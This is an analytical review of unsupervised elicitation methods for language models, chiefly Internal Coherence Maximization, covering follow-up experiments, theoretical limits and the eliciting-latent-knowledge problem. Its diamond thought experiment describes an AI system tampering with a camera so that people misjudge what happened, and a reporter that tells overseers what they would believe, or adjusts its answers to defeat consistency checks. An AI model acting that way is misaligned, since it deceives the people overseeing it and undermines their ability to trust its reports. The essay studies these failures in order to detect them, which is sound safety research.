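Several groups have applied ICM to tasks the original paper did not cover. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested it on moral judgments with four openly available models. On 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of crowd workers' judgments about everyday situations, ICM labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Three of the four models did slightly better when fine-tuned on these labels than when fine-tuned on human labels.

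On ETHICS, a benchmark covering several moral theories, fine-tuning on human labels did better than ICM's raw labels, but fine-tuning on the ICM labels closed the gap on most tasks. ICM's gains varied by task, with Mistral 7B's accuracy rising from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant.

The models in the comparison with human labels differed in more than their labels. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as fine-tuned chat models, whereas the self-labeled models started from pretraining alone. The correct answers in both benchmarks also come from human judgments, so a high score shows agreement with people, not better moral judgment than theirs.

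"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also reports that ICM reduced social bias. In its test, models judged whether people of 213 identities have the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and failing to affirm a right counted as an error. The average error rate was 12.0% for pretrained models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% with ICM. But some of the improvement might come from a known failure of ICM, which is giving every example the same label, because a model that marked every statement True would make no errors on this test.

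*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, which shares one author with the original ICM paper, tested whether a model could work out the opinions and preferences of particular groups. In addition to the global survey, ICM labels came close to gold labels with Llama 70B on three other datasets:

- 81.9% against 81.0% on American political opinions;
- 78.7% against 79.2% on which style of reply a user prefers;
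- 4.29 against 4.44, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how well written answers represented a political group.

Across six models and four datasets, ICM beat gold labels in 8 of 24 combinations. On the global survey, only Llama 70B matched gold labels, and most of the other models got about half to two-thirds of the improvement that gold labels gave. The smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM examples than with none on three of the four datasets. These results support the idea that the method needs a capable model. But on users' preferred styles, the smaller model in each family gained more than the larger one, perhaps because the task was already easy for both.

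A smaller experiment adds little evidence. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 66.0% of 500 mathematics problems after training on ICM labels, compared with 64.2% after a supervised method. The difference of nine problems could easily be chance, and the model's score on a general test of chat ability fell from 12.2 to 8.4.

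In the survey experiment, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* also added four correct human labels for each of the three countries where ICM had done worst, on the questions where ICM was least confident, and reran the search. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when the four labels were on randomly chosen questions. The search used a single random seed, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the result suggests that when a model's training data contains little about a group, a few well-chosen human labels can greatly improve the model's own labels.

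## The case that only what the model already associates with the task can be elicited

The four correct labels in the survey experiment helped because they provided information missing from the questions and the model's own guesses. On the second view of unsupervised elicitation, this reflects a general limit. Without labels, only the task description and the examples indicate which concept a person wants, and the model interprets both through associations it formed in pretraining. If those associations do not lead the model to that concept, searching over its own labels will not find it, even if the model could apply the concept perfectly once told what it was. Wen and colleagues list this as one of the two main limitations of their method.

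### The sun poems

Wen and colleagues designed the sun-poem task to be impossible for their method, ICM. They imagined a person who really likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers designed the prompts and filtered the results so that exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". With Llama 70B, ICM picked that poem no more often than random guessing would.

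Their explanation is that the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The model should follow the rule easily after seeing some correct labels, so the experiment does not test whether ICM can reach a concept that a model never learned.

An average accuracy of 50% could arise in two ways. The labels could have nothing to do with the sun, which is how Wen and colleagues interpret the result. Or every run could separate the poems perfectly by whether they mention the sun, but with the labels reversed in half of the runs. In that case, the model would have found the distinction, and one correct label would be enough to determine which group should be preferred.

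Contrast-consistent search, the earlier method based on logical consistency alone, looks for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates true from false, but its objective does not determine which end is "true". Wen and colleagues therefore scored it both ways on each benchmark and reported the higher accuracy, which requires gold labels. Even with this help, it reached 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, so it also had trouble finding the right distinction, especially on Alpaca, where it barely did.

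### Two users with opposite tastes

A short proof shows why no unsupervised method could reliably solve the sun task. Suppose Ana always prefers the poem that mentions the sun, and Ben always prefers the one that doesn't. Both give the method the same pairs of poems, the same instruction to judge which poem is better, and the same consistency rule.

1. The labels depend only on the model, what the user submitted and any random choices in the search. With the same random choices, Ana and Ben get the same labels.
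2. Ana and Ben disagree about every pair, so each label is right for exactly one of them.
3. If a fraction *a* of the labels is right for Ana, then 1 − *a* is right for Ben. Their accuracies sum to 100%.

Their average accuracies over many runs also sum to 100%, so no method can do better than 50% for both of them. The proof doesn't depend on ICM or Llama, so a more capable model, more poems or a longer search wouldn't change the sum.

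A method could still get 90% for Ana, but it would then get 10% for Ben. To do well for Ana, it needs something that favors her rule over Ben's in advance. Llama could have had such a bias by accident, perhaps because it associates sunlight with pleasant poetry. The chance-level result suggests that it had no strong bias either way. The experiment adds little else to the proof, so it illustrates the limit more than it tests it.

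Ordinary tasks avoid the problem because people who want opposite things usually describe them differently. In the blog experiment, someone who wanted the posts by women would have given the model a different prompt. If the prompt had only asked which post was "better", the model's ability to tell the two groups apart would have been just as hard to elicit as the sun rule.

The same applies to mathematics. A user could submit the usual GSM8K prompt while secretly wanting correct solutions marked False. ICM, which is 77% accurate for everyone else, would be 23% accurate for this user. This hardly matters in practice, because people almost never use "True" to mean "incorrect". But the convention that "True" means "correct" is information from people, which the model learned from their writing.

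The limit is also a matter of degree. If someone privately prefers rhyming poems, and the model's idea of a good poem agrees with that preference on 70% of the pairs, labels that follow the model's idea will be correct for that person on 70% of the pairs. The sun rule is an extreme case because it has so little to do with what the prompt asks.

Some informal evidence suggests that the wording of the task matters on ordinary benchmarks too. In a forum discussion of the paper by Wen and colleagues, a commenter who was replicating the method credited much of its success to consistency and to words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts. The commenter also had the system label moral dilemmas to see which moral distinction it would find. The result reminded them of principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction in which data vary most. They gave no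 accuracy figures for either observation.

### Why the search misses the sun labels

The proof shows that the method can't determine which group of poems the user prefers, but it doesn't explain why ICM failed to sort the poems by the sun. This is puzzling because the sun labels should be easy to predict from one another. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts each sun label with probability 0.95 given the others, but each label based on its concept of a good poem with probability only 0.7, since quality is vague. With α = 50, each sun label then lowers the ICM score by 2.6 points and each quality label lowers it by 17.8. The sun labels would therefore score much higher than the quality labels, and so would the sun labels reversed.

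Wen and colleagues do not discuss this puzzle. Judging from how the score and the search work, the search probably never gets near the sun labels. The score would not rule them out, because mutual predictability includes no penalty for picking out an unlikely concept, as in the example with the sauces.

However, the search begins with about eight random labels. The probability that all eight follow the sun rule, or all eight follow its reverse, is 2 in 256, or less than 1%. Usually, about half follow each, so the labels give the model no evidence that the sun matters. The model has to rely on the word "better" and what it already associates with good poems. Each label it adds follows those associations and joins the prompt for the next, which strengthens the pattern.

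Later steps are unlikely to undo this. Except when it repairs contradictions, the search only proposes the label to which the model currently assigns the highest probability. The sun rule would become apparent only if many labels changed together, but the search changes a few at a time, and the model would assign a low probability to each of those changes.

Coherence, the related measure that predicts each label only from earlier ones, does count the bits needed to identify a concept. If the model initially gives a probability of about 1 in 1,000 to "better" meaning "mentions the sun", identifying that concept takes about 10 bits, spread over the first few labels. After that, with the same invented probabilities, each sun label adds 0.07 bits and each quality label adds 0.51. The sun labels would make up for the initial 10 bits after about 23 examples, so on a large dataset they would also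 score better on coherence.

A better search might therefore give most users worse results. Someone who wanted ordinary judgments of poems' quality could instead get the poems sorted by whether they mention the sun, because that rule is easier to follow consistently.

Qiu and colleagues observed something similar with writing style. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, then rewrite each answer in light of the others for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. One answer about photosynthesis included "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Nobody had asked for this style, but it made the answers more alike. Qiu and colleagues describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked and say that two others gave less consistent results. The experiment measured only style,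 not whether the answers were correct.

### What a concept costs in bits

Qiu and colleagues' theory relates the description length of a set of labels, measured in bits, to how accurately a method can recover them. The description is short for labels to which the model already assigns a high probability as a group, and long for labels that follow no pattern the model can detect.

Suppose a person provides correct labels for N examples drawn at random from a larger set. The method then considers every possible labeling of the whole set and chooses the one with the best balance between agreeing with the person's labels and being cheap. Let K be the cost in bits of the correct labeling. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen labeling on the whole set is at least

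1 − √[(2G + 2 · log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2K + log₂ e.

Here δ is the risk that the guarantee fails because the sample was unlucky. Qiu and colleagues call G the optimality gap. It is small when the model already finds the correct labeling plausible. With 1,000 labeled examples and δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

| Cost of the correct labeling | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 89% |
| 10 bits | 77% |
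| 60 bits | 50% |
| 1,000 bits | none |

If a labeling takes 10 bits to encode, the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 1,000. For a task with thousands of examples, that makes it a leading candidate among a huge number of possible labelings. A labeling that takes 1,000 bits is as hard to guess as the results of 1,000 coin flips. The formula then gives a negative minimum accuracy, which guarantees nothing. In both cases, the actual accuracy could be much higher than the minimum.

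The bit count covers the whole labeling, including remaining uncertainty about individual examples. If it takes 10 bits to pick out a concept and the model then predicts each of 10,000 labels with probability 0.99, the remaining uncertainty adds 145 bits. The guarantee falls to about 20%, which is useless for a choice between True and False. The bound is therefore informative only for concepts that the model can identify in few bits and apply with almost no uncertainty.

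The bound fits the second view because, with the same 1,000 labels, it guarantees a lot for a concept that is plausible under the model and nothing for an arbitrary one. But it guarantees nothing without correct labels (N = 0), so it applies only to methods that have some.

Qiu and colleagues argue that methods like ICM can work without labels because the pretrained model's predictions, which they call the prior, already contain the supervision. Maximizing coherence uses no labels, but the model learned what is plausible from its training data, so they call the whole process semi-supervised.

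If the supervision comes from the prior, changing the prior should change what coherence favors. Qiu and colleagues tested this by measuring the coherence of eight models' answers to open-ended research questions, using different Qwen3 models as the prior. They compared the results with the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which reply is better. As the prior got larger, the match with the ratings improved most for pretrained priors, less for those trained to reason, and least for those trained to chat. The evidence is weak because it covers only eight models and the ratings measure what people prefer rather than what is true.

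### Does the theory cover elicitation without labels?

Like the bound, Qiu and colleagues' theorem about when self-improvement works assumes some correct labels. They prove that, among methods that penalize labelings according to a prior, the prior closest to the process behind the true data gives the highest lower bound on accuracy.

The theorem also applies only when δ is small enough that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits the labeling requires. At δ = 0.05, log₂(1/δ) is about 4.3, so the theorem does not cover even the 10-bit concept in the table. Qiu and colleagues caution that a method with the best worst-case guarantee can still do worse than others on typical tasks, and they have not compared the method with alternatives experimentally.

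Their explanation of what happens without any labels starts from an identity. Write "old" for the data the model has already trained on and "new" for the labels a method chooses. If the order of training does not matter, then

log P(new | old) + log P(old) = log P(new) + log P(old | new).

The old data are fixed, so the second term on the left is constant. The most coherent labels according to the pretrained model are therefore the ones that fit together on their own and also make the old data easier to predict. For example, correct labels on mathematics problems should fit the worked solutions in the training data better than incorrect labels do. This doesn't help with Ana and Ben, because the old data contain nothing about either of them. In real models, the order of training matters somewhat, so the identity is only approximate.

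Based on this identity, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximizing coherence alone leads to about the same result as the method with labels. The number of unlabeled examples would have to be proportional to the amount of relevant data the model trained on. If there are too many, the new labels can fit one another without fitting what the model learned earlier. If the examples are unrelated to the model's training data, the optimality gap becomes infinite.

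Their argument for the conjecture relies on two unproved approximations: that a model's total training loss is roughly proportional to its accuracy times the number of examples, and that averages over examples become stable as the dataset grows. They say that they use the conjecture only for intuition and for choosing settings, and that nothing else in the paper depends on it. The case that elicitation works without labels therefore still depends on experiments, even for familiar concepts.

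According to Qiu and colleagues, elicitation succeeds only if the correct labeling is more coherent than the average labeling sampled from the model's predictions. The correct answer doesn't have to be the one the model rates most likely on every question, since the other labels can correct some mistakes. In their account, maximizing coherence strengthens the model's existing tendency toward truth but does not create one.

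This condition can't be enough without labels, though. Ana's labeling could meet it, because the sun rule is easy to follow once the model has identified it. But Ben's labeling would meet it equally well, and no method can give both of them the labeling they want.

### Supplying the missing information

Under the second view, people can still often supply what is missing with little effort. If Ana asks for the poem that mentions the sun, her prompt no longer matches Ben's, so the proof no longer applies. Wen and colleagues say their method still needs a description written by people because control over the resulting model's behavior is limited.

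A few labels can also be enough to identify the user's rule. Suppose the model considers 1,000 features that might make a poem better, each of which the user could like or dislike. That makes 2,000 possible rules. Ana's first label rules out Ben's rule. If the other features are unrelated to the sun, each of the other wrong rules has a 50% chance of agreeing with any given label. After 11 labels, about one wrong rule should remain on average, and after 20 labels the chance that any remains is about 1 in 500. Donoway and colleagues likewise found that eliciting a skill takes far less information than teaching it.

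A third option is to change the model's associations. Qiu and colleagues note that any trainable model can serve as the prior, including one trained on human preferences. A model fine-tuned on Ana's essays about poetry might pick the sun poems without labels, although the essays would then provide the supervision.

The number of labels a model needs before it follows a rule is also a useful measure of salience. Without such a measure, the claim that only salient concepts can be elicited risks being true by definition, since researchers could call any concept a method failed to elicit "not salient". With it, they could rank concepts by how many labels each one needs, then check whether unsupervised methods succeed on those that need the fewest.

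Supporters of the first view can accept all of this, because indicating a concept is much easier than applying it well. In the blog experiment, one sentence specified which posts to pick, even though the annotators could not pick them reliably. A person can therefore direct a model to a skill that the person lacks, but only with words for the concept or a few examples that they can label correctly.

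## The worry that coherent labels report what people would believe

A clear prompt doesn't always determine which labels a model should produce. If the prompt asks whether claims are true, the model could label them by what it has worked out or by what people would say. Writers usually call something true when they believe it, so both labelings fit how the word is used. Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 for models that learn from human answers, and it may also affect models that learn from their own answers.

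### The diamond and the camera

In their thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might end with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the camera. People would rate this footage as highly as footage of the real diamond.

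The predictor can't reliably forecast this footage without representing the picture in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal calculations. The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases, where people can follow every action and are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

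This training rewards the direct translator and the human simulator equally because they agree in every simple case. They differ once the picture is in front of the camera. The translator reports the diamond's location according to the predictor and answers "no", while the simulator predicts what a person watching would conclude and answers "yes". But the training data contains no correctly labeled example of this case, because the picture would fool the people who write the labels.

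Any mistakes in the training answers favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think that if 10,000 answers are enough to learn the translator, training could tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. Crowdsourced labels have a far higher error rate.

Labels from better-informed people lead to a simulator of a better-informed person, which can still differ from the translator. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find, and a trusted operator uses one of them to fake the footage, then labels the result. An observer who checked only a few of the others would get this case wrong, so training on the label would favor the translator over a simulator of that observer. A simulator of an observer who checks all 100 would also match the label, but it would miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

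Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But the translator gets more complicated as the predictor does, and could eventually become more complicated than the simulator. Starting from a pretrained language model might also make the simulator simpler, because the model has already learned a lot about how people reason in order to predict what they write.

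### Checking answers against one another

Christiano and colleagues suggest another remedy, similar to ICM, of running the predictor on many inputs and penalizing reporters whose answers don't fit together. Suppose two runs are almost identical, but in one the picture in front of the camera tears. A human simulator reports tampering only in the run where people can see the tear, and someone comparing the two runs could notice this discrepancy.

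They also give a statistical example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the system stops him, which it does 1% of the time. In another 1% of cases, the system tampers with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Repeatedly reading the same location in memory looks innocent but helps corrupt the camera. When this action occurs, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, but people don't see that the action matters and still put the chance at 1%.

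The diamond then looks safe in about half of the cases with this action. A person watching would think it about equally likely that the system stopped the robber or that it tampered with the camera, and would rarely need both explanations. A human simulator therefore reports tampering and a safe diamond in about 25% of the cases each, but both together in less than 1%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of the cases and a safe diamond in 1%, and the two coincide about as often as they would by chance. A penalty for the simulator's strange correlation would thus favor the translator.

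The counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent. It starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that would expose it, and changes some answers to cancel them. To do this, it has to know in which direction people's expectations are wrong, which could take many runs of the predictor to find out. But a model only twice as large as the human one might reveal the same errors, and running it many times would take little compute compared with translating from a predictor a trillion times larger.

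Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people usually need other standards, such as simplicity, to choose between consistent stories. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive. There might still be a consistency check that makes cheating require much more computation than translating.

### Human beliefs as a coherent set of labels

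ICM uses no human labels, so annotator errors, even at a rate of one in 10,000, can't push the model toward the human simulator. But the method still has to choose among coherent labelings. One of these matches human beliefs, which the model has seen expressed in an enormous amount of text.

Labels that report what people would believe can satisfy ICM's consistency rules, because someone who believes a popular misconception usually rejects the claims that contradict it, and the rules require little more than that. Wen and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability also enforces subtler, probabilistic kinds of consistency that simple rules can't express. However, the model learned from human text which beliefs go together, so human beliefs may also be consistent in these ways.

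Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 claims about the safety of medicines. People judge 900 of them correctly. Each of the other 100 is a false claim that some herbal remedy is safer than a synthetic drug. People mark these True because they believe natural remedies are always safer. The model was trained on the clinical evidence and could work out the right answers. The numbers are invented.

If the labels follow human belief, the model predicts each of them from the others with an average probability of 0.92. If they follow the truth, the average is 0.90. Using these as geometric averages, the mutual predictability of each set is

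human beliefs: 1,000 × ln 0.92 ≈ −83

truth: 1,000 × ln 0.90 ≈ −105.

Neither set breaks a consistency rule, so the weight α multiplies both sums and doesn't change which is larger. The human set scores higher. Its labels are 90% accurate, but all the mistakes are on the claims where people needed the model's help. If the two probabilities are swapped, the scores are too, and the true set scores higher. The medicines' safety is the same in both cases, so the result depends on which labeling is more salient to the model.

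Only the 100 disputed claims determine which set scores higher. If the model gives the 900 shared labels a probability of 0.93 in either set, the totals imply a probability of about 0.83 for each popular mistake and 0.67 for each correct label that replaces it. The human set scores higher because the model is better at predicting answers that follow a simple false rule than at predicting the correct answers to these claims.

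If people's 100 errors were instead scattered at random, the model might give each one a probability of only 0.1. The human set would then score about −296, far below the true set. Coherence is therefore good at removing careless mistakes but can preserve shared errors. More unlabeled claims of the same kind wouldn't help remove those shared errors. With 2,000 claims, the human set would score about −167 and the true set about −211, doubling the human set's lead.

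True claims never contradict one another, which could help distinguish them from what people believe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that people's judgments change with how one asks for them and don't obey the rules of probability. A strict enough set of consistency checks might expose these contradictions. But the model could also follow what a careful person would believe, which would avoid most of the contradictions but still include the popular mistakes.

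The example also assumes that the model has worked out the right answers. If it has only learned the popular belief about herbal remedies, the human labels may be the best it can produce, and the problem is missing knowledge rather than a failure to report it.

### The argument that few features resemble truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the earlier method that uses logical consistency alone. Collin Burns, who later worked on ICM, has given the most developed reply to this worry. He agrees that an unsupervised method might find human beliefs when researchers want the model's own. But he expects a model to represent only a few truth-like features, which behave logically as truth does. For instance, if a claim has such a feature, its negation lacks it.

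When a model processes an answer, it may benefit from representing whether the answer is true and whether people would think so. It would rarely benefit from representing whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt asks about him. If researchers could list the few features that the model represents, they would need very little information to choose the right one. Burns imagines that one to three bits would usually be enough. Even if they needed ten bits, they would be choosing among only 1,024 candidates, compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 claims.

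Some recent evidence suggests that capable models have a small number of such features. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that a single latent state can reconstruct the most capable models' behavior across 16 prompts asking for different kinds of outputs and decisions, with an AUC above 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests that the models don't switch between many incompatible sets of beliefs. But a state that represents human opinion could produce equally coherent behavior, and the study could miss a feature that none of the 16 prompts brings out.

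The work on the diamond suggests there may be more candidates. "What people would say" could mean what a casual observer would say, what an expert would say, or what an expert would say after checking all 100 software flaws. A model trained on text by all kinds of people plausibly represents several of these. The prompt can add more. Canavan and colleagues note that contrast-consistent search can end up sorting claims by whether a character in the prompt agrees with them. The list could still be short enough for Burns's purposes, but it would contain candidates that are much harder to distinguish from the truth than an ordinary person's opinion is.

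The truth also has to be on the list. Burns argues that if a prompt contained very difficult questions with correct answers, a good enough model would continue with correct answers to similar questions, provided it knew them. To do this, it would have to represent that the text so far was true, just as it represents that a review is positive in order to predict the next sentence. He put the chance that future models will represent truth this way at about 75–80%, largely because developers could adjust the prompt or the training if models didn't do so by default. A researcher who discussed the argument with him also thought this outcome more likely than not, but stressed that the model might represent the truth in a form that is hard to decode.

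The same reasoning applies to human beliefs, though. If the prompt contains difficult questions with popular wrong answers, a good predictor should continue with more popular wrong answers. Either pattern could persist once enough labels follow it. As with the sun poems, the model's existing associations probably determine which pattern ICM follows.

Burns also guessed in 2022 that the models of that time represented roughly what a person would say is true and nothing more. If so, an experiment on one of those models could succeed without showing that the method can pick out a model's own beliefs when they differ from what a person would say. Today's models are far more capable, but they may not connect everything they have worked out to sentences. Burns gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program with superhuman concepts that have no connection to language.

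### Telling the features apart without the answers

Burns suggests listing the candidates by finding one truth-like feature and then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it. In the medicine example, this search would miss the truth after finding human belief. The two agree on 900 of the 1,000 claims, so if the claims are split about evenly between true and false, their correlation is about 0.8. A labeling uncorrelated with human belief would have to disagree with it on about half the claims. The search would need a milder requirement, such as a penalty for agreeing too often, and the researchers would have to guess how strong to make it. This is a problem with one version of the idea, which Burns offered only as a sketch.

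If the search does find both sets of labels, Burns proposes choosing between them by looking at questions so difficult that only the model can answer them. The feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50% on these questions, because people would say they don't know, while the feature for the model's own beliefs should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

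This test wouldn't work directly on the herbal remedies, where people are confidently wrong. Researchers could instead identify the model's own beliefs on other questions, such as unsolved problems in chemistry, then use the same feature to label the remedies. This works only if the model uses one feature for both subjects and no other candidate feature gives confident answers about the chemistry. A feature for what an overconfident expert would say, or for what people would believe after years of further research, could also pass the test. Confidence was a poor guide in the experiments by Canavan and colleagues.

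Burns considers a harder case, in which the model also represents what a misaligned AI, one with harmful goals, would say. His rough hypothesis is that a simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from the model's representation of the liar than from the model's representation of the truth.

Another approach compares what a model reports with what it does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops a test from the idea that an agent's actions shouldn't contain information about the world that its beliefs lack. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of rain every day but recommends an umbrella mainly on days when it rains. Its recommendations then help predict the weather even given the reported 30%, so it can't be acting rationally on that number alone.

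To apply the test, researchers train one statistical model to predict what happened from the reported beliefs, and another to predict it from both the beliefs and the actions. If adding the actions improves the predictions, no nearly rational agent could hold the reported beliefs and act that way. This could expose a reporter that outputs "the diamond is safe" while the system acts as though the diamond is gone. But the test requires researchers to know what happened, which they don't in the cases where they most need the reporter. They would have to run it on questions whose answers come out later and assume that the result holds for the other cases. A reporter that passes could still be reporting human beliefs, since the model might act on those beliefs too.

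A few verified answers might be more practical. Someone checking medicine claims at random would need to check about 22 to have a 90% chance of including at least one of the 100 disputed ones. With both sets of labels, they can go straight to a claim where the sets differ, and one good clinical trial could show which set to reject. A list of candidate sets would therefore be useful even if people still had to supply the last bit of information. However, the trial wouldn't rule out a simulator of someone who had read its results, and some questions have no equivalent of a trial.

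To avoid choosing among reporters, Christiano and colleagues would in practice train many different ones and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They expect a faulty reporter to give the answers people would give, so a warning from even one reporter deserves attention. But they add that this reasoning fails if the reporters are trained to differ for the sake of it. A search that penalizes agreement trains them this way, so some of its candidates might raise alarms for no good reason.

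### Does the worry apply to ICM?

In the forum discussion of the paper by Wen and colleagues, someone asked whether ICM was meant to address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Fabien Roger, one of the paper's authors, replied that it was at least related. He sees ICM, like contrast-consistent search, as an attempt at an "average-case" version of the problem, where the goal is a method that works on the models people actually train. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject a proposal if it has a single plausible counterexample. ICM could still be useful even if it fails their standard.

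Roger didn't claim that ICM had solved the average-case problem either. He said his excitement would depend on how well it works when a model can predict very well what people want to hear but has reached a different conclusion. The medicine example is such a case, but the sun poems aren't, because their prompt left out what the user wanted.

ICM may be more exposed to this worry than the earlier method from Burns and colleagues, which looked for truth in a model's internal activations. They avoided the model's outputs because a pretrained model's outputs mostly predict what people would say. ICM computes its score from such outputs. Putting many labeled examples in the prompt can change what the model predicts, but the model is still predicting how a text would continue.

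Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability solves a known weakness of contrast-consistent search, which is that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency. Mutual predictability rules out features that the model can't predict from one example to the next. But a popular false belief can be very predictable, so it wouldn't rule out the medicine example.

Roger later became less sure that mutual predictability matters as much as he had thought. In the same discussion, he reported that a similar idea, applied to the activations of Llama 2 13B with 100 unlabeled examples, closed about 100% of the gap to supervised training in standard tests. Follow-up work found that contrast-consistent search and similar techniques did about as well. He now thinks that the activation version of ICM, like contrast-consistent search, mostly looks for the split that separates the examples by the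 widest margin. Such a method would find whatever separates the examples most clearly, which could be the truth or human belief.

In their follow-up, Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may be more salient to a model than truth. Their datasets instead use features such as political leaning, extra punctuation and a character who agrees with one of the answers. These can show whether a method follows the most salient feature, but none is a false belief that most people share and that appears throughout the model's training text.

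Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised predictors, in the hope that at least one would be right, and adding correct labels from an easier task to rule out the wrong features. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Easy labels can rule out punctuation, which gives the wrong answer on many easy questions, but they can't rule out human belief, because people answer the easy questions correctly.

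## Does beating human labels show knowledge that people lack?

A model that only predicts what people believe can beat human labels. Annotators misread questions, get tired or click the wrong option, and a model that predicts the most common answer avoids these slips. It can score higher than any one annotator without having any knowledge that people in general lack. Interpreting a win over human labels therefore requires knowing how the model achieved it.

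### Three ways to beat human labels

A model can average out random mistakes in human labels. Its labels then match what most people would choose, and a larger panel of annotators would give the same improvement.

A model can also avoid an error that people share. Many people believe that the color red makes bulls charge, so asking more people doesn't help. But they can understand the correction that a bull reacts to the cape's movement and charges at a blue cape too. In cases like this, somebody already knows the right answer or could find and explain it.

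A model can also use a distinction that people cannot draw. For example, two groups of texts might differ in how often they use hundreds of common words, by amounts too small for a reader to notice. Annotators could not label these texts by reading them, even if someone explained the pattern.

Voting helps to tell random mistakes from shared ones. Take five annotators who are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently. Their majority is right when at least three of them are:

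P(3 right) + P(4 right) + P(5 right) = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

If the five always err together, they cast identical votes and the majority stays at 60%.

Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that on three quarters of the questions, each annotator is right 75% of the time and errs independently. The other quarter involve a popular misconception, and each annotator is right only 15% of the time on those. Each annotator's average accuracy is still 60%.

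| How the annotators err | One annotator | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 | How often two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on every question | 60% | 68% | 98% | 52% |
| Misconception on a quarter of the questions | 60% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Always together | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

With five annotators, the majority vote is about 68% accurate with or without the misconception, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the misconception. A much larger panel would reveal it, and so would the rate at which annotators agree with one another.

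A model that predicted the vote of the 101 people in the middle row would score 75%. It would beat the typical annotator by 15 points but would still get nearly every question about the misconception wrong.

### What the original tests can detect

On Alpaca, which has pairs of replies to compare, Wen and colleagues compared ICM with labels from one person per pair but scored both against the majority of four people. This favors a model that averages out random mistakes. Suppose one reply in each pair is better, and each of the four raters independently picks it 70% of the time. Excluding ties, their majority is right about 89% of the time. A fifth, equally skilled rater would agree with that majority on only 65% of the pairs, while a model that always picked the better reply would agree on 89%. The model could lead by more than 20 points just by consistently applying a standard that everyone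 shares.

ICM beat a model fine-tuned on the human labels by 2.5 points on Alpaca. Fine-tuning on thousands of labels averages out some of their random mistakes, and ICM may simply have removed more of them. A model also could not raise its Alpaca score by avoiding an error that most raters shared. If most raters preferred a confident but false reply, a model that rejected it for being false would lose a point.

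TruthfulQA comes closer to testing for errors that people share, because its questions invite popular misconceptions. But people wrote its answers, so somebody knew the truth about each question, and the model may have read the corrections during pretraining. A model could do well here by predicting what a well-informed skeptic would write, without working anything out. Wen and colleagues also compared ICM on this task only with gold labels and GPT-4o's labels, not with labels from ordinary people.

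The leak in the consistency rule weakens the evidence further. If a question has six candidate answers, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label them True or False. A rule that groups the answers by their gold labels leaves only two, since the model just has to decide which group is true. Choosing among 64 equally likely options takes six bits of information, and the rule can supply up to five of them, leaving one for the model. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule for comparison and warn that it may have raised their own TruthfulQA scores as well as ICM's.

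Among the tasks with human labels to beat, only the blog post task has a target that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the examples. The model was 80% accurate on it and the annotators were 60% accurate. A majority vote of five annotators wouldn't close that gap, but a larger panel might. If the annotators' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 17 people with 60% accuracy would match the model. At the 53.8% accuracy the annotators had on the training pairs, it would take more than 100 people.

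Whether a crowd could do this depends on how much the annotators share stereotypes, such as assuming that posts about football come from men. Wen and colleagues collected five labels for every pair, enough to measure agreement, but they report only accuracy and that no annotator contradicted themselves. If two annotators agreed on about 52% of the pairs, their mistakes would look independent, and averaging more votes should help. Much higher agreement would suggest shared mistakes, which a larger panel would repeat.

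In either case, the concept is familiar. The annotators understood the question and lacked only reliable cues for answering it. Testing whether people can learn those cues would require another experiment, in which annotators study correctly labeled pairs before judging new ones. The result so far shows that a model can apply a human concept better than a few untrained readers. That is useful, but the model doesn't need a concept that people lack to do it.

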